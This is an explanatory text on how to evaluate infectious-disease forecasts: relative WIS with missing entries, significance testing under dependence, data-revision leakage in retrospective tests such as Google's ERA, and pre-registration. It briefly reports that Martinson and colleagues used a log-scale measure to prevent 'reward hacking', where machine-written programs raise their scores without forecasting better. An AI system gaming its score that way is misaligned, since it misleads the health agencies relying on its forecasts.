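*EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to judge forecasts based on wastewater data. Each entry below is the row's mean score divided by the column's.

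| | A | B | Baseline | Geometric mean | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8/6 = 1.33 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| B | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1 | 23/30 = 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Baseline | 10/8 = 1.25 | 30/23 = 1.30 | 1 | 1.18 | 1 |

B now leads, with a relative WIS of 0.71 to A's 0.87. A's relative WIS is worse than its ratio of 0.80 to the baseline because it also includes the comparison with B, in which A scored worse.

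The geometric mean includes each method's ratio to itself, which is always 1, because this makes relative WIS equal the ordinary skill ratio when every method forecasts every task. In that case θ_ij is s_i/s_j, where s is a mean score over all tasks, and everything except s_i/s_baseline cancels in the third step. When methods skip tasks, relative WIS is not exactly a percentage improvement on the baseline. Reading B's relative WIS that way gives a 29% improvement, but its mean score was 23% below the baseline's on the same weeks.

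Missing forecasts from one method can also change how two others rank. Suppose a third method, C, scores 8 in easy weeks and 36 in hard ones. B and C both forecast every week, and C has the better mean score, 22 against 23. But B has the better relative WIS, 0.72 against 0.75, because relative WIS also includes each method's ratio to A, which covers only easy weeks, where B is better. Without A, C would rank first. When two methods have forecast the same tasks, comparing their mean scores directly is safer.

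### The weeks a method skipped

Relative WIS relies on the assumption that A's ratios to the other methods would have stayed about the same in the hard weeks. It does not show how A would actually have done in them. In the example, the ratios could not all have stayed the same. A would have scored 40 in the hard weeks if it had kept its ratio of 0.80 to the baseline, but 53 if it had kept its ratio of 1.33 to B.

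The ranking can easily be wrong. A would have beaten B, with a mean of 22.5, if it had scored 37 in the hard weeks. But if A simply extrapolated growth, it might have scored 70 around the peak, giving it a mean of 39, well above the baseline's 30.

Teams often have reasons to skip particular weeks. A modeller may hold back a forecast that looks absurd, or join a hub only after a new variant has made the old models fail. Relative WIS removes the advantage of skipping weeks that are hard for everyone, but a team can still improve its score by skipping weeks that are especially hard for its own method. Bosse and colleagues therefore recommend checking which forecasts are missing before scoring the ones that were submitted.

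### Other ways to handle gaps

An evaluator can compare methods on a **common subset**, the tasks that every method forecast. This needs no assumption about missing forecasts, but the result applies only to the tasks that remain, which are the easy weeks in the example. The subset also shrinks quickly as methods are added. If 28 methods each skipped a random fifth of the tasks, only 0.2% of tasks would have forecasts from all 28. In practice the skipped tasks overlap more, but a single team that covers few places can still remove most of the data.

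**Minimum participation.** Cramer and colleagues accepted a weekly submission only if it covered at least 25 of 51 places (the states and the nation), all four horizons and every quantile. To be eligible for comparison, a model needed such submissions in at least 47 of 79 weeks. Any two eligible models therefore shared at least 15 weeks, but in principle could have had no places in common. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only methods that are at least 50% complete, to avoid pairs with no overlap.

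Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that these rules exclude specialized models and models that joined late. They partly made up for this by also scoring four phases of the pandemic separately, so a model that joined in 2021 could still qualify for the Delta phase. Their rankings held up when they changed the thresholds, which suggests the exact cut-off mattered little in that hub.

**Ranks within each task.** Cramer and colleagues also ranked the models on every task and rescaled the ranks from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

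standardized rank = 1 − (rank − 1)/(number of models − 1).

If ranks are scaled from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, third place among 11 models scores 0.8 whether the week was easy or hard to forecast. But a model that does slightly worse than its competitors can get the same rank as one that does far worse, and third place means less in a week when the best teams didn't submit forecasts.

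**Filling gaps with the baseline.** *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for general time-series models, substitutes a seasonal baseline's error whenever a model crashes or runs out of time. In the example, A would get the baseline's 50 in the hard weeks, for a mean of 29. That is a sensible estimate of the average error an agency would have had if it used A when available and the baseline otherwise, but a poor measure of A's accuracy. Under this rule, a good method scores worse for joining late, and a bad one can score better by missing the weeks it would have forecast worst.

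**Regression.** An evaluator can model the scores directly:

log WIS = method effect + place effect + date effect + horizon effect + error.

The place, date and horizon effects account for how hard each task is, and the method effects give each method's ratio to the baseline. In a least-squares fit with only easy and hard weeks, hard weeks are 5.8 times as hard as easy ones, and the ratios are 0.86 for A and 0.69 for B. These estimates imply a score of 46 for A in the hard weeks, between the 40 and 53 above.

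Regression therefore relies on much the same assumption as relative WIS, but it makes the assumption explicit and lets the evaluator relax it. Adding an effect for each combination of method and epidemic phase would account for a method that forecasts well in quiet weeks and badly at peaks. But if a method never forecast a peak, no regression can estimate its effect at peaks from its scores.

Taking the logarithm of a score after calculating it also makes the score improper, as the section on scale explained, and is impossible when the score is zero. A Poisson regression avoids both problems by modelling the logarithm of the expected score. With complete data, it reproduces the skill ratio exactly.

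Few hub evaluations still use regression, although the UK team's analysis of English forecasts did. *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support* (Sherratt, 2024) describes ongoing work that models the European hub's interval scores by method type and by how closely each model was adapted to its target.

| Approach | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 8 | 23 |
| Ratio to the baseline, common subset | 0.80 | 0.60 |
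| Ratio to the baseline, at least 60% of weeks | Excluded | 0.77 |
| Ratio to the baseline, gaps filled with the baseline | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Relative WIS | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Regression on log scores | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Poisson regression | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Every adjustment that keeps A in the comparison ranks B first. For a hub with many partial entries, relative WIS with a participation rule is a reasonable default. If the order changes on the common subset, the evaluator should report that the methods are too close to separate.

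### How few independent events the scores contain

With 50 states and 79 weeks, each method has 3,950 scores at a single horizon. These scores are far from independent, because neighbouring states share a wave and an unexpected change in one week carries over into the next.

Suppose the score differences between two methods have a correlation of 0.5 between any two states in the same week. By the formula used earlier for overlapping datasets, 50 states are then worth about two independent ones. If the correlation between one week and the next is φ = 0.8 and fades geometrically, 79 weeks are worth about

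79 × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) = 8.8

independent weeks. Together, the 3,950 scores carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the dependence would report a standard error about 15 times too small.

Cramer and colleagues say these correlations are one reason rigorous comparison is difficult. Sherratt and colleagues left out formal tests because it was unclear how best to apply them across many models. Several workable options exist for comparing just two methods.

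### The Diebold–Mariano test

This test asks whether the average difference between two methods' scores is further from zero than chance would explain. The evaluator first averages each method's scores over all places on each date, then subtracts one average from the other to get a difference d_t. With T dates and a horizon of h weeks, the statistic is

DM = mean of d_t / √(V/T),

V = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + … + γ_(h−1)).

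Here γ_0 is the variance of the differences and γ_k is the covariance between differences k weeks apart. If the methods are equally accurate, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The covariances can decide the result. Suppose method X's average score is 3 points lower than Y's over 60 weeks of four-week forecasts, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 8. Forecasts made a week apart share three of the four weeks they look across, so correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at successive lags are plausible. Then

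V = 64 × (1 + 2 × 1.5) = 256.

DM is −1.45, with a p-value of about 0.15, so X's lead could easily be luck. Without the covariances, DM would be −2.9 and the p-value 0.004.

Averaging over places first removes the need to model how states are related. But the test then covers only the overall average, in which large places count most unless the evaluator rescales the scores. The test also assumes that the mean and covariances of the differences stay stable over time, which is doubtful for epidemics because the differences are tiny in summer and huge at a peak.

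### Bootstraps and permutation tests

A block bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the record thousands of times. Each time, the evaluator draws runs of consecutive weeks at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the original. Each run includes every place and method for those weeks. The middle 95% of the results from these records gives a 95% confidence interval.

The method works for almost any summary, including relative WIS, because the evaluator can rerun all the pairwise comparisons on each new record. It assumes that separate blocks are nearly independent and that the record contains enough of them. Short blocks split waves and make the interval too narrow, but long blocks leave very few blocks to draw from.

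A permutation test assumes that if two methods are equally good, each difference between their scores could just as well have had the opposite sign. The evaluator flips the signs at random many times, and the p-value is the share of those trials in which the average difference is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. This assumes that the differences are independent. If X beats Y in eight weeks out of eight, the p-value is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. But if those weeks belong to only two waves, the evaluator should flip each wave as a whole, and the p-value becomes 2/2² = 0.5.

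Bosse and colleagues warn that the permutation and rank tests in their scoringutils software assume independent scores, and they suggest first averaging the scores within each forecast date. Averaging accounts for dependence between places but not between weeks.

Some recent studies still pool scores across weeks and places. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga and colleagues compared models for COVID-19 admissions in Virginia with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They treated scores from many weeks and neighbouring health regions as independent samples. The test also ignores that both models forecast the same weeks, which is the most useful information for comparing them. They also describe the direction of the test backwards, since a lower cumulative curve means higher scores. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but the test is weak support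 for their conclusion that wastewater data improve the forecasts.

### Dengue in Mexico

Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, used TimesFM, a Google foundation model, to forecast monthly dengue cases in about 2,450 Mexican municipalities from January 2020 to August 2025. They then added numerical descriptions of each municipality, which another Google model had derived from search trends, maps, weather and air quality. They combined a Diebold–Mariano test with a block bootstrap to test whether the descriptions improved the WIS.

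The record contains up to about 167,000 municipality-months. Muslim and colleagues applied the Diebold–Mariano test to the series of monthly scores, which has at most 68 values. They calculated the confidence interval by resampling three-month blocks and checked the result with six- and twelve-month blocks.

| Horizon | Change in mean WIS | Diebold–Mariano p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.0051 | Below 0.001 |
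| 3 months | +0.0028 | 0.140 |
| 6 months | +0.0039 | 0.074 |

At one month, the 95% interval ran from −0.0081 to −0.0027, and the improvement held for all three block lengths. At three and six months, the forecasts were slightly worse with the descriptions, but the difference was not clear.

This analysis is much better than treating every municipality-month as separate evidence. Its main weakness is that the record covers fewer than six years, with especially heavy dengue in 2023 and 2024, so even with twelve-month blocks, the analysis reshuffles the same few seasons.

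An average improvement can also be statistically significant when most places don't benefit. The one-month forecasts improved in 47.6% of municipalities, and the median municipality did slightly worse. The average improved because the gains were larger than the losses and came mainly where dengue was circulating. The p-value alone gives a municipality with few cases little reason to add the descriptions.

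### Correcting for many comparisons

A hub with 28 models has 378 pairs of models to compare. If all the models were equally good, about 19 pairs would still appear significantly different in tests at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 378 would need a p-value below 0.00013. It is valid however the tests are related, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 5% × k/m, then counts the k smallest as findings. This limits the expected share of false findings among them to 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively related. Both corrections need valid p-values.

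Muslim and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct p-values for forecasts of new cholera outbreaks in 403 health zones of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Among other measures, they calculated the share of each week's five highest-ranked zones that went on to have a new outbreak. Adding the place descriptions raised this share from 36% to 42% for outbreaks within eight weeks, with a corrected p-value of 0.013. For outbreaks within one week, the share fell from 28% to 26%. The uncorrected interval for that fall excluded zero, but the corrected p-value from a permutation test was 0.103.

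The evidence for the eight-week result is weaker than its p-value implies. The permutation test flipped the sign of each week separately, as if the weeks were independent, but the eight-week outbreak windows for two successive weeks overlap by seven weeks. The 89 test weeks contain only about eleven separate eight-week periods. Flipping signs in longer blocks, as in the dengue analysis, would have been a stricter test.

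*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) proposes replacing tables of p-values with simultaneous confidence bands. A simultaneous 95% band is meant to contain the true skill scores for all the horizons, places or methods being compared at once 95% of the time, whereas an ordinary 95% interval is meant to do this for only one score. One version uses a block bootstrap to set the band's width from the 95th percentile of the largest standardized error across all the comparisons.

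In an economics example from Pohle and colleagues, a model improved on its rival at every horizon, by 15% at the shortest. Allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the intervals, and the simultaneous bands were wider still. Only the improvements up to the third quarter remained significant. In simulations with strong dependence over time, even the bootstrap bands were too narrow when there were many comparisons, so they recommend the more cautious Bonferroni version for time series.

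None of these methods can make up for having few waves. If an evaluator swaps two models' scores a whole season at a time, the smallest possible p-value with n seasons is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.06 for five seasons and 0.03 for six. FluSight had completed five seasons of forecasting hospital admissions by late 2026, so even a model that won all five would fall just short of the 5% level on this strict test. Differences between states add some evidence within each season, but much less than thousands of independent scores would.

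## Testing on past data or on forecasts made in advance

Hub archives contain few seasons, and most teams have gaps in their records. Evaluators can avoid both problems by running every method on past data themselves. They can then test every method on the same tasks and include epidemics from long before the first hub. Developers can also try far more ideas this way, because they don't have to wait a winter to test each one on real forecasts. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) had a language model write up to 2,000 forecasting programs in a single search.

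The argument for forecasts made in advance is that nobody can use an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In a test on past data, the tester already has the outcome, and it can influence the forecasts without the tester noticing.

However, a record of forecasts made in advance builds up slowly. FluSight took more than a decade to produce the ten seasons that Hines and colleagues reviewed. A single model's record is usually shorter, and the model changes along the way. The diffusion model InfluPaint ranked 24th of 27 models by mean WIS in 2023–24 and was among the top models in 2024–25, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). Its developers had improved the algorithm over its three seasons in FluSight, so there is little evidence about how good the latest version is.

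### How outcomes leak into a test

The most common form of leakage in disease forecasting comes from data revisions. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the count for a recent week can keep changing after a forecast is due. Suppose a state publishes these admissions:

| | Published after week 2 | Published after week 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 80 | 110 | 120 |
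| Week 3 | – | 95 | 130 |

After week 2, the counts available to forecasters showed admissions falling from 100 to 80, but the final counts showed a rise to 120. A tester who uses the final counts gives every method data on a rise that nobody could see at the time. The table below compares three simple forecasts for week 3, when the final count was 130.

| | Using counts published after week 2 | Using final counts |
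|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 80 (error 50) | 120 (error 10) |
| Extend the latest growth | 64 (error 66) | 144 (error 14) |
| Seasonal average | 110 (error 20) | 110 (error 20) |

The seasonal average was the best of the three methods in real time but the worst when tested on final counts. Methods that rely on the latest count gain the most from final data, so giving it to every method doesn't make a test fair.

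Tuning on the test period is harder to notice. In the invented outbreak from the section on baselines, weekly cases were 100, 200, 400, 800, 800, 400, 200 and 100. Extending the trend gave a total error of 4,200, against 2,300 for a flat forecast. Suppose the developer studies these errors and adds a rule that no forecast may exceed 800. The trend forecast's total error falls to 1,000, and it looks much better than the flat one. But if the next outbreak has the same shape and peaks at 200, the rule changes nothing, and the trend forecast's error is 1,050, against 575 for the flat forecast. A developer can do this honestly, since studying a model's worst forecasts and fixing them is a normal way to work.

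Random splits cause leakage when the training and test data share an epidemic. For example, if the tester hides week 6 of an outbreak and trains on all the other weeks, a model can average weeks 5 and 7 and predict 500, close to the true 400. A real forecaster in week 5 would not have the count for week 7 and might predict 800. Leakage also occurs across places, as with neighbouring states in IDOBE's random split.

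A foundation model's pretraining data can include the data used to test it. For example, a model asked in 2026 to forecast US influenza from mid-November 2022 might predict the early December peak correctly because it was trained on data from that winter. This problem has already affected GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark. Aygün and colleagues report that its organisers changed their definition of "zero-shot" forecasting, meaning forecasting without training on the series being forecast, in August 2025 because test data had leaked widely into foundation models. Language models that write forecasting programs carry a similar risk, because their training text may describe how the test season went.

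### Archived data versions and rolling-origin tests

An archive of data versions stores every release of a dataset with its publication date. In the example above, a tester forecasting week 3 would load the column published after week 2 and use the final column only for scoring. Delphi also uses such an archive to find the states whose influenza counts change most after publication, so forecasters know where the latest figures are least reliable.

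A rolling-origin test repeats the forecaster's work for each date in turn:

1. Load the data version that was available on the forecast date.
2. Fit the model and choose its settings using only outcomes known by then.
3. Make the forecasts and store them.
4. Move to the next forecast date and start again.

The second step is easy to get wrong with longer horizons. The outcome of a four-week forecast made on 1 December isn't known until the end of the month, so a tester can't use it as a training example for a forecast made on 15 December.

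A rolling origin prevents the leakage that random splits cause, because the training data always end before the test data begin. It prevents leakage from later data revisions only if the tester also loads the data as they stood on each forecast date. It doesn't remove what a model learned in pretraining, and the only reliable remedy for that is to test on outcomes later than the pretraining data. It also doesn't stop a developer from running the whole test, changing the model and running it again. To prevent this, the developer has to set aside some seasons and score the model on them only once.

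The need for archives also reduces the main advantage of testing on past data. A broad benchmark can include polio and smallpox epidemics from decades ago, but the weekly data releases from that time probably haven't survived. Testers could instead withhold the latest few weeks of data from every method. This would remove the counts most likely to be revised, but it would also make the test harder than real forecasting.

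Another option is to define the target so that revisions matter less. The COVID-19 hub for Germany and Poland counted cases and deaths by the date national authorities received the report, so later reports usually did not change the counts for earlier weeks. However, such counts follow the epidemic less closely than counts by the date symptoms began.

### An AI system that beat the CDC ensemble on past data

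Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is the best-known recent case of a strong result on past data. Aygün and colleagues described it in a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. ERA uses a language model to rewrite a forecasting program, then runs and scores the new version. A search algorithm then picks the next version to rewrite, balancing high-scoring programs against ones it has rarely tried.

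In a rolling-origin test on the 2024–25 season, Aygün and colleagues used ERA to forecast COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a model by its WIS over the previous six weeks, after training it on data from before those weeks, going back to August 2020. The resulting model, Google Retrospective, had a mean WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC COVID-19 hub's ensemble.

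But they used one version of the data, from 1 May 2025, for the whole season. They acknowledge that this ignores differences from the data available on each forecast date. A forecast dated December 2024 could therefore use counts that hospitals corrected in later months, while the hub's teams had only the counts published by December.

ERA also produced 14 models that beat the CDC ensemble in a separate test, a result featured in the paper's abstract. This test included 624 forecast tasks across 52 places and four horizons, but they all came from the same few weeks, with only three forecast dates in April 2025.

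The paper's replications have a similar problem. ERA rebuilt eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions and ran them on corrected data, whereas the originals had used the data available at the time. Six of the new versions scored better than the originals. Aygün and colleagues take this as evidence that ERA writes better programs, but an exact copy of a hub model could also have beaten the original because of the corrected data. They could have checked this by running one unmodified hub model on both versions of the data.

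### How much of the lead was leakage

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (August 2026), Bracher and Funk examined where ERA's advantage came from, using forecasts provided by Aygün and colleagues. They sorted 1,430 combinations of state and week into five groups by how much the latest count available to forecasters later changed. In each group, they divided the mean WIS of Google Retrospective by that of the CDC ensemble, so a value below 1 favours Google.

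| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | Google's WIS / ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's model was 11% better than the ensemble overall. It was 31% better where the latest count changed by more than a quarter, but no better where the data hardly changed.

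The pattern is clearer when state-weeks are grouped by the number of admissions added or removed. In the 61% of state-weeks where the count changed by no more than ten admissions, the ratio was 0.98. In the 19% where it changed by more than 25, the ratio was 0.81. These figures imply that the second group accounted for very roughly three-quarters of the total improvement.

A few extreme cases had a large effect on the difference in WIS. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions accounted for 20% of it. Mean WIS in those state-weeks was 88 for Google and 189 for the ensemble. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the difference. Hospital data are especially prone to revision over the holidays.

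Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain. The evidence is strong that it explains most of the gain, but weaker that it explains all of it. Google's model was still 8% better in state-weeks where the latest count was revised by only 1–5%, and a revision that small seems unlikely to produce such an advantage alone. Earlier counts may also have been revised, which this grouping would miss. State-weeks with large revisions may also differ in other ways, such as being closer to Christmas. Bracher and Funk did not rerun ERA with archived data, which would separate these explanations.

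In their analysis, Google's clear lead over the one forecast they compared it with becomes a tie, at least where revisions were negligible. They did not rank the hub's other models again, so it is unknown where Google's model would have finished among them.

They also stress that this is not evidence against ERA as a method. Matching the CDC ensemble would be impressive, since few individual models do. They criticize how researchers use the hubs' archives, because many studies run a new model on final data, compare it with forecasts made in real time and mention the difference in data only as a limitation. For studies that have to use past data, they recommend reconstructing the data forecasters had at the time, and they point to new software, EpiBenchmark, that retrieves and freezes old data versions.

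### The same approach in real time

The 2025–26 season provided a test without this flaw. Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts when FluSight opened in November 2025, and also joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's entry, Google_SAI-FluEns, among the contributing models.

*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of machine-written models "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. It did so for RSV despite having little past data to learn from. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier test, call the real-time performance convincing and note that the model led the rankings for all three diseases.

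This is much better evidence that AI-written models can match the best human-run forecasts. It doesn't confirm the 11% lead for 2024–25, because the team had substantially changed the method, from selecting a single model for each period to combining several. Relative performance can also vary a lot from one season to the next.

One season is still a small sample. Even if the Google ensemble had clearly beaten the hub ensemble for all three diseases, the strict permutation test from the previous section would give a p-value of 2/2³ = 0.25, with each disease's season counted as one independent event. Data from a second and third winter would provide more evidence than any further analysis of the first.

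Real-time submission also leaves some choices about scoring open. Google Research (2026) reported in April that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. The rankings it showed used the WIS on log counts, whereas the test on past data had used the WIS on ordinary counts. A national agency concerned with total admissions would want to see both. Nicholas Reich, who runs the leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the study by Martinson and colleagues. These ties are less worrying for influenza and COVID-19 because anyone can check the scores against the hubs' public files. RSV had no public leaderboard, and Google relied on its own analysis.

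Martinson and colleagues still used past data to learn which parts of their system mattered. They removed or changed one part at a time and found that optimising a log-scale measure prevented "reward hacking", in which a program improves its score without forecasting better. Testing this in real time would have meant submitting every variant for a whole season. Past data suit this kind of question because the variants all have the same information and leakage is less likely to favour one of them, though it still can if some variants rely more on the latest count.

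### What registration fixed in Germany and Poland

Making forecasts in advance prevents forecasters from using hindsight, but evaluators can still choose the score, baseline, time period and data source after seeing the results. Pre-registration limits this by requiring evaluators to publish their evaluation plan first.

Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) registered the plan for *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Thirteen teams then forecast cases and deaths for ten weeks as the second wave arrived. The plan named the weighted interval score (WIS) as the main score and the median of all models as the main ensemble. It also gave any missing forecast the worst score another team received for the same task, so teams could not gain by skipping difficult weeks.

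Naming one ensemble in advance mattered because the researchers also calculated two others. For German deaths one week ahead, an ensemble weighted by past accuracy did better than the median ensemble, with a mean WIS of 114 against 135. For German cases, the median ensemble did better, with 8,094 against 9,358. Without a registered choice, the researchers could have emphasised whichever ensemble did best for each target.

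The plan specified only one baseline, which repeated the last value. The researchers later added one that extended recent growth and one that used exponential smoothing, because they wanted comparisons that were simple but less naive. The table gives the median ensemble's skill ratio against each baseline for forecasts one week ahead.

| | Last value (registered) | Recent growth (added) | Exponential smoothing (added) |
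|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Deaths, Germany | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Cases, Poland | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Deaths, Poland | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The ensemble nearly halved the error for German deaths compared with the registered baseline, but it did no better than a simple extension of recent growth, because deaths in Germany rose steadily for most of the period. A registered plan can therefore commit researchers to a baseline that turns out to be too easy to beat.

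Teams could forecast the counts published by either ECDC or Johns Hopkins University, and the plan made ECDC's the primary source. ECDC stopped publishing daily data on 14 December, five days before the study ended, so the last week was evaluated with figures from the German and Polish authorities. Those figures had agreed with ECDC's until then. The researchers also repeated the whole evaluation with the Johns Hopkins data and found similar results overall.

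Problems with the data can affect forecasts made in advance too. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Only two teams, both based in Poland, allowed for this in their forecasts. Knowing how a country reports its cases is part of a forecaster's skill, and a test on cleaned-up data would not have measured it.

### Hindsight about variants and lockdowns

Even a perfect data archive can't remove every kind of hindsight, as the study's second part shows. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) covered twelve weeks of forecasts from January to March 2021. German cases began to rise again in late February as the Alpha variant spread. Only two of the models for Germany explicitly included the variant, and they did so from 1 March, when the rise was already visible. One of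 them, Karlen-pypm, went from the lowest forecast of all the models to the highest.

Anyone building a model today to test on that spring would include Alpha from the start. Even with only the data that forecasters had in February 2021, they could still benefit from knowing which of many possible threats turned out to matter. Lockdowns raise the same problem, because anyone testing a model afterwards knows when restrictions were tightened. Two Polish teams predicted the April peak well, partly because they had expected the government to tighten restrictions in late March.

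Registering the studies did not make up for their short periods either. For German cases two weeks ahead, the median ensemble was hardly better than repeating the last value in the first ten weeks (skill ratio 0.98), but the ratio fell to 0.73 in the next twelve weeks. Restrictions changed less in the second period, which made forecasting easier. Under largely the same rules, Bracher and colleagues concluded in 2021 that ensembles were good but not outstanding, and in 2022 that they were very good.

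Developers can learn more from each season by submitting two entries, one they keep improving and one they leave unchanged. They can first choose the model using archived versions of past data. If both entries do better the next year, the season was probably easier relative to the baseline. If only the updated entry does better, the changes probably helped. InfluPaint's rise between 2023–24 and 2024–25 would be much easier to interpret if the old version had kept forecasting alongside the new one.

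## Why a method that wins in one setting fails in another

The ensemble's advantage over a flat forecast for German cases grew between the two study periods, partly because the epidemic had changed. An agency that knows which changes matter can judge whether a method is likely to perform as well in its own setting.

### Before, during and after the peak

Suppose an outbreak has 100, 160, 240, 320, 370, 380, 340, 270, 200 and 150 cases in ten consecutive weeks. The table shows the absolute errors of two forecasts. The flat forecast repeats the latest weekly count, and the trend forecast adds the latest weekly change to that count once for each week ahead.

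| Forecast made in week | Latest count | Flat, 1 week ahead | Trend, 1 week ahead | Flat, 3 weeks ahead | Trend, 3 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 20 | 210 | 30 |
| 3 | 240 | 80 | 0 | 140 | 100 |
| 4 | 320 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 220 |
| 5 | 370 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 250 |
| 6 | 380 | 40 | 50 | 180 | 210 |
| 7 | 340 | 70 | 30 | 190 | 70 |
| Total | | 330 | 170 | 840 | 880 |

One week ahead, the trend forecast is better whenever the next change is in the same direction as the latest one and more than half as large. This holds for most of the rise and the fall, but not in weeks 5 and 6, when the weekly change goes from a rise of 50 cases to a rise of 10 and then to a fall of 40.

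A forecast with a longer horizon is more likely to cross the peak. At three weeks, the flat forecast beats the trend in three of the six weeks instead of two, and its total error is slightly lower. An evaluator using the same outbreak would rank the trend first at the shorter horizon and the flat forecast first at the longer one.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) is the largest evaluation of real forecasts by epidemic phase. It scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. Each week in each state was labelled as rising, peak, falling or low, based on estimates of how many people each case was infecting.

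Most models scored worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. Forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be the peak.

The hub's baseline beat most teams in rising and falling weeks, even though it always predicts no change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals. A team could predict the right direction and still score worse than the baseline because its intervals were too narrow.

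Their scores for each phase can mislead, because they divided each score by the baseline's average over all phases. Suppose the baseline scores 20 in rising weeks and 10 on average, and a model scores 15 in rising weeks. Its published ratio would be 1.5, although it beat the baseline by 25% in those weeks. Evaluators can also split the raw WIS by whether the target is rising, flat or falling, as Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025) did in *Boxplots illustrating the impact of surveillance conditions on forecast accuracy*.

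Lopez and colleagues found that only seven of 22 models beat the naive baseline when forecasting cases for states and territories, and 11 did for the whole country. These results are less favourable than their summary, since they write in their abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline.

### Small places

Most of these models also had a better relative WIS in large places than in small ones. LANL-GrowthRate, for example, did better than the baseline for the nation and the states but worse in smaller counties.

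Chance explains at least part of the difference between settings. Suppose misjudging the trend causes an error of 20% of the count for the baseline and 10% for a new method. In a large state, nearly all of the error comes from misjudging the trend, so the skill ratio (the method's error divided by the baseline's) is about 0.5. In a county that expects 11 cases, the count will typically be off by about 30% even if the forecaster predicts the trend perfectly. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the method's total error is √(10² + 30²) = 32% and the baseline's is √(20² + 30²) = 36%. The ratio is 0.88, although the method predicts the trend just as well in the county as in the state.

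Size can't be the whole explanation, because three teams did better in smaller places and the hub's ensemble did about equally well everywhere. Lopez and colleagues also mention that some forecasting systems for other diseases were more accurate at the local level, probably because a county's own epidemic is a better guide to its future than the statewide epidemic.

### Regular seasons and exceptional years

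Dengue has a clear season in Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico, but some years have far more cases than others. Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues (2019), in *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics*, compared 16 teams' forecasts for these cities. Every four weeks, each team forecast the week of the season's peak, the number of cases in that week and the season's total. The teams first forecast four seasons that they could use to develop their models, then four more as a test.

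Many teams beat a seasonal ARIMA model on the size of the peak and the season's total, but not on the week of the peak. A seasonal model learns the usual timing best. *Weekly dengue forecasts in Iquitos, Peru; San Juan, Puerto Rico; and Singapore* reports that its ARIMA forecasts for Iquitos followed the rise and fall of each season but hardly varied from year to year, so they could not distinguish a large epidemic from a small one. A seasonal method can therefore outperform others for several ordinary years and then fail in a large epidemic, when hospitals most need a forecast.

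In the challenge, too, scores were lower in seasons with high or late peaks. For forecasts made in the first 24 weeks of the test seasons, five different teams led on the six combinations of city and target. The winner was the same as in the earlier seasons for only one of the six. If all 16 teams had been equally good, chance would have produced about 0.4 repeat winners on average, so the individual wins are weak evidence that any team was especially suited to one city.

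### Short records and long horizons

The length of the record affects which methods can learn from it. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 neural models on US regional influenza, using about 20 years of data on influenza-like illness but only about three on hospital admissions.

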